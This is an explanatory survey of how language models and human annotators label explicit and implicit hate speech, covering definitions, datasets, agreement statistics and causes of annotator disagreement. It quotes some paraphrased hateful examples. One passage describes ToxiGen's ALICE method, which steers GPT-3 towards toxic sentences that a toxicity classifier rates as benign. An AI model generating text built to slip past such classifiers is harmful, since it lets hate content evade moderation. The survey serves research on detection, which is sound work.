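# Language models and human annotators on explicit and implicit hate speech

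## What do explicit hate, implicit hate and human annotation mean?

Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, gender or sexuality. Social media companies look for it to remove it, and researchers look for it to study it. Both need labels that record whether each post is hateful. Human annotators, who may be crowdworkers paid by the task, trained assistants or subject experts, used to read the posts and label them. Large language models now do a growing share of this work. These programs learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and they can follow written instructions.

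How closely a model's labels match those of human annotators depends a good deal on how explicit the hate is. A reader has little to infer from an open threat that contains a slur, but may have to infer almost all of the hateful meaning of a sarcastic remark.

### Hate speech and offensive language

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* offers a working definition of hate speech as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. It adds that international law contains no universal definition. Companies therefore write their own. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions of five international and civil-society bodies with those of five platforms, and found two elements in all ten, a protected target and hostile content. The definitions otherwise differ. For instance, Meta's policy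 names dehumanising speech and harmful stereotypes, which the United Nations definition does not mention.

People who build datasets also have to define hate speech, and usually the hard part is separating it from language that is only offensive. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) asked crowdworkers to sort tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that aims to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. A tweet that quotes a rap lyric containing a sexist insult may offend many readers without doing either, so it counts as offensive language. They told workers to consider context, and warned them that no single word, however offensive, made a tweet hateful. Every tweet in the sample contained a term from a hate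 speech lexicon, but only 5% were labelled hate speech by a majority of coders, while 76% were labelled offensive language.

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, distinguished hate speech from offensive language by the reason for the insult. They defined offensive language as rude or vulgar words meant to insult a person or group. Their definition of hate speech includes insults only when they are made "on the basis of attributes such as race, religion, ethnic origin". In trial rounds, crowdworkers kept confusing the labels for rude, abusive and aggressive posts. The researchers merged those labels into "abusive" and kept "hateful" separate, but workers still sometimes confused the two.

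The two definitions differ slightly in scope. A tweet that humiliates a football club's supporters fits the literal wording of the first, which requires only a targeted group, but hardly fits the second.

### Explicit and implicit hate

The distinction between explicit and implicit abuse comes from a typology that Waseem, Davidson and colleagues proposed in *Understanding Abuse* (2017). They wanted to resolve contradictions between research teams' guidelines, under which one team could label a message hate speech and another could label it merely derogatory. They argued that most of the differences between kinds of abuse depend on whether the abuse targets a particular person or entity or a group in general, and whether it is explicit or implicit. Combining these two distinctions gives four categories, which they illustrated with examples from earlier studies.

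| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Directed at someone in particular** | Telling a person to kill themselves | Praising a beauty contestant's "breathtaking" intelligence after a poor answer |
| **Aimed at a group in general** | Calling for missiles on a city and the killing of gay people there | Remarking that "most of them", meaning an ethnic group, are good only at mowing lawns |

The typology covers abuse in general, which is a broader category than hate speech. Telling a stranger to kill himself is abusive, but it is not hate speech unless it targets him because of a protected characteristic.

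Waseem and colleagues compare the explicit and implicit columns to denotation and connotation in linguistics, the literal meaning of an expression and the associations a community attaches to it. Explicit abuse is unambiguous only in its *potential* to be abusive, since members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group among themselves. Ordinary words can also be abusive, as when users of some forums wrote "Google" and "skype" as stand-ins for slurs against Black and Jewish people. A list of forbidden words would have missed those posts.

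ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) define implicit hate as coded or indirect language that disparages a protected group or person. Their dataset, *Latent Hatred*, is drawn mainly from the tweets of American hate groups and their followers. One of their examples is ironic: "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". To find the hate, a reader has to notice that the dismay is a pretence and that the real complaint is that Disney avoids hiring Americans now. The reader also has to know that the tweet comes from a hate group or its followers. ElSherief and colleagues explain that, in that setting, the accusation is that Disney hires only non-citizens or, really, only non-whites. Somebody who sees the sentence without this context could fairly take it for a joke about company hiring policy.

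An explicit version would call Disney's foreign staff an ethnic slur and demand that the company throw them out. The reader would not need to know anything about the author to recognize the hate. The dataset's instructions include a blunter example, which threatens to tear another user limb from limb and ends with a racial slur.

Not all implicit hate is hidden in this way. The dataset also labels "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" as implicit hate, although its meaning is plain, because it contains neither a slur nor declared hatred, the two signs of explicit hate in the instructions. Judged by its literal meaning, the same tweet could count as explicit. The implicit class thus includes some posts that need decoding and some that only avoid bad language, and the second kind may be much easier for a model. More recent work still uses the distinction but divides it further. *Sledgehammer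 or Scalpel?* (2026) splits implicit hate into shallow, targeted and context-dependent kinds, on the grounds that a single method handles the mixture badly. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses language models to write background information about a post, because some hate makes sense only to a reader with outside knowledge.

### How people label a post

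*Latent Hatred* used a common labelling procedure. Crowdworkers read definitions and examples of explicit hate, implicit hate and other content, and had to score at least 90% on a five-question test. They were told to imagine themselves as content moderators. They then answered whether each tweet attacked anyone on the basis of protected characteristics, choosing "yes, explicitly", "yes, implicitly" or "no". Under the question, they could read a tip that implicit discrimination may be subtle and that pointing out racism is not hate speech. Three workers labelled each tweet, and its final label was the answer chosen by at least two of them.

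Researchers call the result the gold label, or ground truth, and treat it as the correct answer when they test a classifier. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), for example, gives language models the same three-way choice and lists the crowdworkers as the source of its ground truth.

A majority vote throws information away. In *Latent Hatred* at least two workers agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%, so about half the tweets carry a label that one of their three annotators rejected. A vote of two to one and a vote of three to nil produce the same gold label. Sometimes no majority exists. *HateXplain* (2020), a dataset with the classes hateful, offensive and normal, reports 919 posts on which three annotators chose three different classes, and Davidson and colleagues left such tweets without a label. Nor does adding annotators always produce a clear winner.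 Founta and colleagues collected five judgements per tweet. Four or more annotators agreed on about 56% of the tweets, but on roughly 7.5% the winning label had only two votes out of five. (Even these percentages flatter the annotators somewhat, since people who guessed would also agree now and then. Chance-corrected statistics allow for that.)

### How a model labels the same post

The simplest way to get a label from a language model is to ask for one. Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, pasted tweets from *Latent Hatred* into an early version of ChatGPT and asked for a yes or no on whether each was implicitly hateful, with a one-sentence reason. They collected three answers per tweet, scored each yes as +1, each no as −1 and anything else as 0, and took the sign of the average as the label. A prompt like this, with instructions but no labelled examples,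 is called zero-shot. A few-shot prompt adds a few posts with their correct labels.

A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so a researcher can also read off a graded score in place of a bare yes or no. Girón and colleagues did this by comparing the probabilities of the two permitted answers:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

A trained classifier learns from the human labels. ElSherief and colleagues used 60% of their labelled tweets to train BERT, a small, older type of language model, and kept 20% for tuning and 20% for the final test. During training, the program compares BERT's output on each post with the gold label and adjusts the model's internal weights to shrink the difference. After many rounds, the classifier reproduces those annotators' habits, including where they drew the line between hateful and offensive. A prompted model isn't adjusted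 this way, so it relies on whatever notion of hate it acquired in its general training, plus any definition in the prompt.

Girón and colleagues measured how this difference affects performance. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mistral 24B, one of the two largest models they tested, scored 0.625 on *HateXplain* when prompted and 0.924 after training on that dataset's labels. On HateCheck, a set of sentences written to expose particular weaknesses, the prompted version scored 0.877 and the trained one 0.524, the largest drop among the large language models they trained. Gemma 3 27B, trained on the same posts, scored 0.950 on HateCheck, up from 0.868 when prompted. Training on human labels brings a model closer to the people who supplied them, but it is hard to know beforehand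 whether the gain will carry over to other people's labels.

### Precision, recall and F1

A classifier can disagree with a gold label in two ways. A false positive is a post that it flags as hateful although the gold label is not hateful. A false negative is a post with a hateful gold label that it fails to flag. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful by the gold label, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, so false negatives lower it. A program that flagged everything would have perfect recall and dreadful precision. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only when both are high:

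F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61 on hate speech, which gives an F1 of 0.51. For every 100 hateful tweets, it found 61, missed 39 and wrongly flagged about 78 others. Yet its overall precision was 0.91 and its overall recall 0.90. With one of the three classes at 0.44, a plain average of their precision scores could not exceed 0.81, so the overall figure must give more weight to the larger classes. Three quarters of the tweets were offensive ones, which the classifier handled well. Macro-F1 avoids this problem by averaging the F1 scores of the classes with equal weight. Plain accuracy is even worse for rare classes, because a program that never reported hate speech would still have been about 95% accurate at judging whether these tweets were hate speech.

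### When the model and the gold label differ

All of these measures count a mismatch as the model's mistake, and often it is. The classifier of Davidson and colleagues wrongly marked a tweet in which a gay man welcomed the casting of an openly queer actor, apparently because of the words "gay" and "queer". But the researchers also found mistakes by the annotators. One tweet asked why nobody was boycotting a sports team whose name is a racial slur. Its gold label was hate speech, although the writer was objecting to racism. The researchers suspected that workers had skimmed the tweet and reacted to the slur.

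Such mistakes may be common. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, analysed their classifier's predictions on *HateXplain* and picked out 335 of the roughly 2,000 test posts because their human labels looked doubtful. Without those posts, the classifier's macro-F1 rose from 0.682 to 0.796. This rise is weak evidence that the labels were wrong, since removing posts where a model's prediction differs from the human label is bound to improve its score. Eilertsen and colleagues also grant that some of the 335 may be legitimate disagreements rather than errors.

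The ChatGPT study shows how hard those are to tell apart. All 795 of its tweets had the gold label of implicit hate, and ChatGPT's answer matched that label for 636. Huang and colleagues gave the other 159 to new crowdworkers and scored their answers from −1 (not hateful) to +1 (hateful). When the workers saw only the tweet, they leaned towards ChatGPT's answer, averaging −0.41. When they also saw the original annotators' explanation of what the tweet implied, the average rose to +0.29. The new workers never rated the 636 tweets on which ChatGPT matched the label, so they may have been less inclined to see hate in any tweet. Still, their average rating of the same 159 tweets moved from not hateful to hateful. In one of these tweets, the writer asks whether "identitarianism" has a better future than the alt-right label, and remarks that Identity Evropa, a white nationalist group, seems to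 be moving that way. The original annotators took it to imply that non-white people are enemies. ChatGPT's three answers were "unclear", "yes" and "no".

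## Which benchmarks separate explicit from implicit hate?

The tweet about Identity Evropa comes from *Latent Hatred*, one of the few large benchmarks (labelled datasets for testing models) whose annotators recorded whether a post's hate was explicit or implicit. Research on automatic detection often neglects implicit hate. Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025 and found that only 17 (30.4%) fully addressed it, according to Vergani's (2026) summary in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*. Outdated methods can't fully explain this, since 55.4% of the studies used BERT-like models or large language models.

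A dataset without an explicit/implicit label can still test for implicit hate if its builders chose hateful posts that contain no slurs. But some of those posts may express hatred openly, as in *Latent Hatred*.

### How Latent Hatred was built

ElSherief and colleagues started from a list of US hate groups kept by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation. They sorted the groups into eight ideological clusters, among them white nationalists, Black separatists and anti-Muslim groups, and took the three Twitter accounts with the most followers in each. These accounts posted 4,748,226 tweets, retweets and replies between 2015 and 2017. The researchers then found the 25 words most typical of each cluster, such as "sharia" and "jihad" for the anti-Muslim accounts, and kept only tweets that contained at least one of them.

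Next, to remove open abuse, they dropped every tweet that the classifier of Davidson and colleagues labeled offensive, then deleted any remaining tweet containing a word from either of two online lists of swear words and slurs. By their count, only 3.2% of the hateful posts in the finished corpus contain a swear word, compared with 69.8% in the dataset of Davidson and colleagues.

This makes *Latent Hatred* a rich source of implicit hate but a poor one for explicit hate. Its explicit class contains the posts that a classifier and two word lists missed, so it probably consists largely of hatred stated openly but without slurs or profanity. A model's score on that class is a weak guide to how it would handle an ordinary post containing a slur.

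Crowdworkers labelled the remaining tweets by the procedure described in the previous section. Their majority votes gave 933 explicit, 4,909 implicit and 13,291 non-hateful tweets. ElSherief and colleagues give the total as 19,112, although the counts add up to 19,133. The non-hateful tweets come from the same accounts and contain the same keywords as the hateful ones, so a model can't separate the two by topic alone.

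The workers reached a majority on 95.3% of the tweets, but three people choosing at random among three answers would do so 78% of the time. All three workers agreed on 45.6% of the tweets, which is more informative because random choices would all match only 11% of the time. ElSherief and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.616, which they call moderate. This statistic compares how much ratings differ between tweets with how much they differ between people rating the same tweet, and it equals 1 when all raters agree. The version they used describes the average of several ratings. If that means the three votes on each tweet, the figure for a single worker would be about 0.35.

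The workers' task page showed a tweet's text, the question and the tip, but not the account that posted the tweet. They had to judge examples like the ironic tweet about Disney from the text alone, whereas ElSherief and colleagues interpret it in light of the hate group behind it. Comparing the workers with a model that also sees only the text is fair in this respect, but neither has the context that a follower of the account would have.

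Two other annotators read each implicit tweet and wrote which group it targeted and what it implied. They knew from their instructions that the tweet was already classed as implicit hate. Huang and colleagues later showed explanations of this kind to new crowdworkers, who then saw more hate in the tweets. Those explanations came from people asked to find a hateful meaning, so the shift is weaker evidence that the original label was right than it seems.

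### Six types of implicit hate

ElSherief and colleagues also wanted to know what kind of implicit hate each tweet contained. Crowdworkers agreed less than 30% of the time on three trial batches of about 200 tweets, so the researchers trained three research assistants over seven practice batches. On the next 150 tweets, the assistants reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second check halfway through the work gave 0.55.

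| Type | What it covers | Tweets | Kappa at the two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Casting the majority as the real victims of racism | 1,455 | 0.61, 0.63 |
| Incitement to violence | Flaunting the group's power, or praising hate groups and their ideologies | 1,176 | 0.63, 0.53 |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Tying a group to crime or terrorism; Holocaust denial | 1,032 | 0.67, 0.55 |
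| Inferiority language | Treating a group as lesser, or comparing it to animals or disease | 241 | 0.47, 0.41 |
| Irony | Attacking a group through sarcasm, humour or satire | 134 | 0.40, 0.31 |
| Threats and intimidation | Threatening a group's rights, freedoms or opportunities | 57 | 1.00, 0.66 |

Irony had the lowest agreement both times, even among trained annotators. The perfect kappa for threats means very little, because a batch of 150 tweets with the same mix as the corpus would contain about two threats.

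After the first check, each assistant labelled a separate share of the tweets, so usually only one person judged a tweet's type. The assistants could also answer "not hate", and they chose this for 756 (about 15%) of the 4,909 tweets that the crowd had called implicit hate. The researchers left these 756 tweets out of the typed set without taking a further vote.

They then enlarged the three smallest types by using a BERT classifier trained on the assistants' labels to search 364,300 unlabelled tweets for likely examples, and by adding posts from two other datasets, the Gab Hate Corpus and the Social Bias Inference Corpus. The assistants labelled these additions too, which brought the typed set to 6,346 posts. ElSherief and colleagues concede that posts found by a classifier may be easier for classifiers. Later studies don't all use the same version of the data. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware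 Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, for instance, describes 21,480 tweets, a third of them implicit hate, whereas the share was about a quarter in the crowd's original labels.

### Where other datasets draw the line

The Gab Hate Corpus also has labels for explicit and implicit hate. *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022) describes 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by at least three annotators. It replaces "hate speech" with a narrower term, "hate-based rhetoric", which *The (moral) language of hate*, a later study that used the corpus, defines as language that derogates or dehumanises a protected group or incites violence against it. The annotation guide follows the legal definitions of countries such as Canada and Germany, which protect less speech than the United States does. Annotators marked two kinds of hate-based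 rhetoric, attacks on human dignity and calls for violence, and separately recorded whether the rhetorical framing was explicit or implicit.

Since the posts are a random sample, the corpus gives a better idea of how often hate occurs on Gab. Only 9.1% of the posts are hateful, compared with roughly 30% of the tweets in *Latent Hatred*. The lower rate reduces precision. A model that wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts will produce far more false alarms per hateful post on Gab than on *Latent Hatred*, even if it recognises hate equally well on both.

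In *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages*, Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues (2023) relabelled posts from seven existing datasets under one set of definitions to create ISHate. It has 29,116 messages, of which 10,009 are explicit hate and 1,238 implicit. They define explicit hate as using words whose dictionary meaning is hateful, and implicit hate as requiring the reader to go beyond the literal meaning. A post saying that Black people are dumb is explicit, while one saying that the writer can't tell North Florida from Nigeria is implicit, because the reader has to work out the insult. Four annotators with training in linguistics tested the scheme on 100 messages from each source and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.793 on explicit versus implicit. Two of them then labelled the rest.

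The ISHate annotators reached a higher kappa than the 0.61 and 0.55 that the research assistants reached on *Latent Hatred*, but their task was probably easier. They chose between explicit and implicit, while the assistants chose among six types of implicit hate and could also answer "other" or "not hate".

ISHate shows that whether a post is labelled explicit or implicit depends heavily on the definition. Ocampo and colleagues reviewed 617 tweets from the implicit class of *Latent Hatred* and relabelled 317, slightly more than half, as explicit. Both teams considered these tweets hateful and differed only on whether the hate was open. Much of the implicit class therefore seems to consist of posts that avoid slurs but need no decoding.

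All of ISHate's non-hateful messages come from three of its seven sources, and about two thirds of its implicit hate comes from the other four. A classifier trained on ISHate could therefore appear to recognise implicit hate by learning the style of each source.

### Statements written by a language model

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen* by having the language model GPT-3 write 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups. They first collected example sentences for each group, taking harmless ones from blogs and news articles and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They then prompted GPT-3 with a few examples of one kind, and it generated a similar sentence. They added the best results to the examples and repeated the process until they had between 20 and 50 per group. Each statement is labeled toxic or harmless according to the examples in its prompt, and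 no person has checked most of the statements.

For 14,174 of the statements, the researchers used a second method, ALICE, which tries to fool a toxicity classifier. As GPT-3 writes, ALICE scores each possible next word by combining two probabilities:

score = 0.5 × log P(word, given the text so far) + 0.5 × log P(wrong class, given the text)

The language model supplies the first probability and the classifier the second. When the examples are toxic, the "wrong class" is benign, so ALICE favours sentences that continue in the style of the examples but that the classifier rates as benign.

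Hartvigsen and colleagues call 98.2% of *ToxiGen* implicit because those statements contain no word from a list of profanities. By the same measure, 96.8% of the hate in *Latent Hatred* is implicit, although its crowdworkers labeled only 84% of the hateful tweets implicit. Ocampo and colleagues, who looked at literal meaning, classed as explicit 183 of the 353 *ToxiGen* statements they used.

The prompt labels are also unreliable for toxic statements. In a separate test, the researchers used each of 125 prompts to generate one statement with ALICE and one without it, then asked people to rate all 250. For the statements generated without ALICE, people confirmed 95.2% of the benign labels but only 67.7% of the toxic ones. With ALICE, they confirmed only 40.3% of the toxic labels, presumably because steering a sentence towards a harmless-looking form often made it harmless. Each percentage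 is based on only about 60 prompts, but if they are roughly right, a model that disagreed with many of *ToxiGen*'s toxic labels would agree with human readers.

A human-rated test set of 792 statements is safer to use. Three crowdworkers rated the harmfulness of each statement from 1 to 5. All three agreed on whether a statement was toxic, benign or ambiguous in 55% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46. For 90.5% of the statements, a majority of the raters thought a person had written them.

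Even text that sounds human may be easier to classify if it repeats one writer's habits. HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on hateful text, scored an AUC of 0.57 on this test set and 0.60 on *Latent Hatred* before seeing any *ToxiGen* data. After training on *ToxiGen*, it scored 0.96 and 0.67. The statements were hard for HateBERT at first, and some were written to fool it, but they evidently share patterns that a classifier can learn and that tweets mostly lack.

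### Datasets that measure something nearby

Researchers often test models for implicit hate on datasets that have no label for it. *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024), for example, treats four datasets as implicit hate benchmarks: *Latent Hatred*, *ToxiGen*, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and DynaHate, a set of 41,255 entries that people and a model produced together.

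Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, built the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) to capture what posts imply. For example, most listeners would infer from "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" that women are less qualified. The corpus contains 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Three crowdworkers from the US or Canada answered questions about each post, including whether it could offend anyone, whether the writer meant to offend and whether it concerned a group. If it did, they named the group and described the stereotype in their own words. Pairs of workers agreed on offensiveness 76% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51.

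These free-text answers are useful for testing whether a model can explain an insinuation. But the offensiveness label is much broader than hate speech, since it covers calling an acquaintance a moron. ElSherief and colleagues found that 31% of the posts take one form, a question leading up to a mean joke. The workers were 82% white, which may matter for posts about other groups.

*HateXplain* contains about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Its annotators labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, named the targeted community, and marked the words they based their decision on. They didn't separate explicit from implicit hate. Some implicit hate may well be in the normal class, since Eilertsen and colleagues found derogatory language about identity groups there.

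*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) replaces the yes-or-no label with a scale designed to adjust for annotators' perspectives. The corpus has 50,070 social media comments and 11,143 annotators, who answered ten questions about each comment they read. Nine cover sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, attack or defence, dehumanisation, violence and genocide, and the tenth asks whether the comment is hate speech. A statistical model called the Rasch model combines the answers into one score that runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide. The scale measures how extreme a comment is but does not separately measure how openly it expresses hate, so a coded call for violence may belong near the top, above a crude insult.

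### HateCheck and its hand-written sentences

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* without using social media posts. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate about what detection systems get wrong. From the answers they devised 29 functional tests, each a set of short sentences that checks one ability. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences and eleven contain harmless ones that resemble them. The harmless sentence "I love immigrants", for example, is meant to catch a model that reacts to any strong feeling about immigrants.

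Most of the sentences come from templates with a gap for a group's name, so a researcher can also see whether a model protects some groups less than others. Five trained annotators labelled each of the 3,901 original sentences, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. The researchers then dropped 173 sentences, leaving 3,728. They dropped 22 because fewer than four annotators had agreed with the intended label, and the rest because they came from the same templates.

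This near-perfect agreement is partly due to how the cases were selected. Röttger and colleagues left out humour, because their interviewees disagreed about when it is hateful, and anything that needs context beyond the sentence. Only one test, with 140 sentences, covers implicit derogation, and its examples include saying that a group belongs in a zoo, a meaning that is easy to infer. HateCheck is therefore a good test of explicit hate and of harmless sentences that look hateful, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a model can detect irony or coded language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) applies the same design to ten languages, with 27 tests in most of them.

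| Dataset | Source | Size | Labellers | Explicit/implicit label | Votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Hatred* | Tweets from US hate groups | 19,112 | Crowdworkers; trained assistants for the types | Yes | 3 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | Gab | 27,665 | Annotators | Yes | At least 3 |
| ISHate | Seven earlier datasets | 29,116 | Annotators with linguistics training | Yes | Not stated |
| *ToxiGen* | GPT-3 | 274,186 | The prompts; crowdworkers for the test set | No | 3, on 792 items |
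| SBIC | Reddit, Twitter, hate sites | 44,671 | Crowdworkers | No | 3 |
| *HateXplain* | Twitter, Gab | About 20,000 | Annotators | No | 3, public |
| HateCheck | Sentences by researchers | 3,728 | Trained annotators | One test of 29 | 5, public |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Social media comments | 50,070 | 11,143 annotators | No | Varies, public |

### Shared posts and public labels

These datasets are less independent than they look in the table. A third of SBIC comes from older Twitter datasets, including those of Davidson and colleagues and of Founta and colleagues. *Latent Hatred* takes posts from SBIC and the Gab Hate Corpus, and ISHate takes examples from *Latent Hatred* and *ToxiGen*. A model that does well on several of these datasets has therefore done well partly on the same examples.

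Reusing datasets can also introduce labels that no person made. Jafari, Allan and Sarwar (2024), in *Target Span Detection for Implicit Harmful Content*, asked three people to mark the words that refer to the targeted group in 50 posts from SBIC, DynaHate and *Latent Hatred*. They then used GPT-3.5 to mark the full set of about 57,000 posts, so a model's score against those marks mainly measures its agreement with GPT-3.5.

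Older benchmarks also carry a risk of contamination, meaning that a model's training data may already include them. ElSherief and colleagues put *Latent Hatred* on GitHub in 2021, and HateCheck's sentences and annotations are also there. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, downloaded the Measuring Hate Speech corpus from Hugging Face, a public site for datasets and models. Language models learn from text collected from the web, so a recent model may have been trained on these posts together with their gold labels. It could then reproduce the annotators' answers instead of assessing the posts. HateCheck is especially exposed because 460 templates produced about 90% of its original sentences, and a model trained on a few sentences from a template could predict the rest.

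Companies seldom disclose exactly what their models were trained on, so it is hard to say how much contamination raises scores on these benchmarks. Contamination would normally push a model towards the gold label, so it can't easily explain why a model disagrees with people. It could more easily explain high agreement on an old public benchmark, and the best check is to repeat the test on newly labelled posts.

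### Implicit labels and individual votes

To judge a model fairly on implicit hate, a researcher needs to know which posts are implicit and how each annotator voted on them. Otherwise, the researcher cannot tell whether the model disagrees with the majority on posts that the annotators agreed on or on posts that divided them.

Few datasets include both individual annotators' votes and labels for explicit and implicit hate. The Hugging Face page for *HateXplain* lists each post's annotators by number, with the label each chose and the group each thought was targeted. For one post, which asks why a vampire series has so much "gay subtext", two annotators chose the same label and named gay people as the target, while the third chose a different label and named no target. But the data doesn't mark the post as explicit or implicit. *Latent Hatred* does make that distinction, but ElSherief and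 colleagues describe majority labels and don't mention releasing the individual votes. Based on its description, the Gab Hate Corpus comes closest to offering both, with a label for explicit or implicit framing and at least three annotators per post.

More recent work is smaller in scope but examines annotator disagreement more closely. *Annotating Hate Speech towards Identity Groups* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) labels implicit hate towards identity groups in part of AbuseEval, an existing dataset of abusive posts. It reports how well the annotators agreed and discusses the cases where they disagreed.

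## Why do human annotators disagree about hate speech?

When two out of three annotators call a post hateful, the third may have skimmed it, or may have read it carefully and come to a different view. The votes alone do not show which. The reason matters when researchers compare a model's labels with human ones. A model that contradicts a careless label may well be right, but when annotators hold different views of what is hateful, any label the model gives will contradict some of them.

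### Careless or confused labelling

Some disagreements come from annotators' mistakes. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), three annotators named the group that each hateful tweet targeted, and they did not agree on a target for 86 tweets. For 83 of these, one annotator answered "none", contrary to the guidelines. For 35 of the 86, annotators chose different groups, and both answers could be right. For example, one tweet called Clinton an old socialist millionaire and added a sexist slur. One annotator took this as an attack on gender and another as an attack on ideology.

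Annotators' votes can split because someone made a mistake or because they honestly disagree, and researchers need evidence beyond the votes to tell which. One way to get it is to give annotators clearer instructions. These should increase agreement among people who are unsure what counts as hate speech, but inattentive people would probably keep disagreeing however good the guidelines were.

### Vague definitions

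Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested whether a definition helps annotators agree. They collected German tweets from early 2016 about refugees, using hashtags such as #RefugeesNotWelcome, and kept 541 after filtering. The researchers labelled these themselves, two to each tweet, and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.38, although they knew the published definitions of hate speech. They then asked 56 other people about 20 of the tweets. Twenty-five of these people saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition.

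Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and the three questions they answered. The usual recommendation is at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable. The definition did not consistently improve agreement, but it changed people's answers. People who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% in the other group. They also gave almost the same answers to "is this hate speech?" and "should Twitter ban it?", probably because Twitter's definition is a list of things that users may not do.

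Individuals disagreed a great deal, but the two groups judged the tweets similarly overall. The share of people who called a tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 between the groups. An average over 25 or 31 people can therefore be fairly stable even when any two of them often differ. Individual disagreement has much more effect on a typical gold label, which is based on only three votes.

Annotators may disagree because a short definition of hate speech leaves too much open to interpretation. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and gave them all the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset.

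| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A definition and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Agreement was 74%, but a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%, because one answer was much more common than the other. Annotators given the short definition agreed no better than those who gave their personal opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Those given the definition seem to have relied on their own views instead.

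With detailed guidelines, agreement was far higher. Since the assignment was random, the other 40 annotators were presumably just as capable of careful work. Carelessness therefore explains little of their disagreement, and most of it seems to come from the freedom that the instructions left them. (The wording and order of questions can also change people's answers, even when the definition stays the same.)

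### Missing context about the speaker and the audience

Even with guidelines, annotators lack facts that a post leaves out, such as who wrote it and for whom. This matters for African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, in which some words that sound rude to outsiders are harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect do not find offensive. Perspective API, a toxicity detector from Alphabet's Jigsaw unit, gave it a score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday".

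Sap and colleagues used a program to estimate tweets' dialect from their words, then compared the estimates with crowdworkers' labels in two widely used datasets. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to label it "offensive" in the dataset of Davidson and colleagues (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in that of Founta and colleagues (0.35). The correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker (−0.06 and 0.14, respectively). The finding is mainly about offensiveness, but it would also affect a study that merges offensive and hateful posts into one class.

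The tweets in African American English could have differed from the others in ways besides dialect, so a correlation doesn't show that the labels were wrong. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which different workers judged the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, a second also learned its likely dialect, and a third received a prompt to think about the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% for those who learned the dialect and 30.1% for those who received the race prompt. The share that workers found offensive *to themselves* was also lower with the race prompt (18.0%, compared with 26.9% for the tweet alone), but the smaller drop with the dialect hint was not statistically significant.

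This is good evidence that missing context changes labels, because the tweets stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the informed labels were right, since three quarters of the workers were white and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Without a hint, workers were also much more likely to rate the same tweets as offensive to somebody than as offensive to themselves, so annotators are more likely to disagree when a question doesn't specify whose offence counts.

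The bias also passed to models. When Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels of Davidson and colleagues, it wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the dialect that the program associated with white users.

### Expertise

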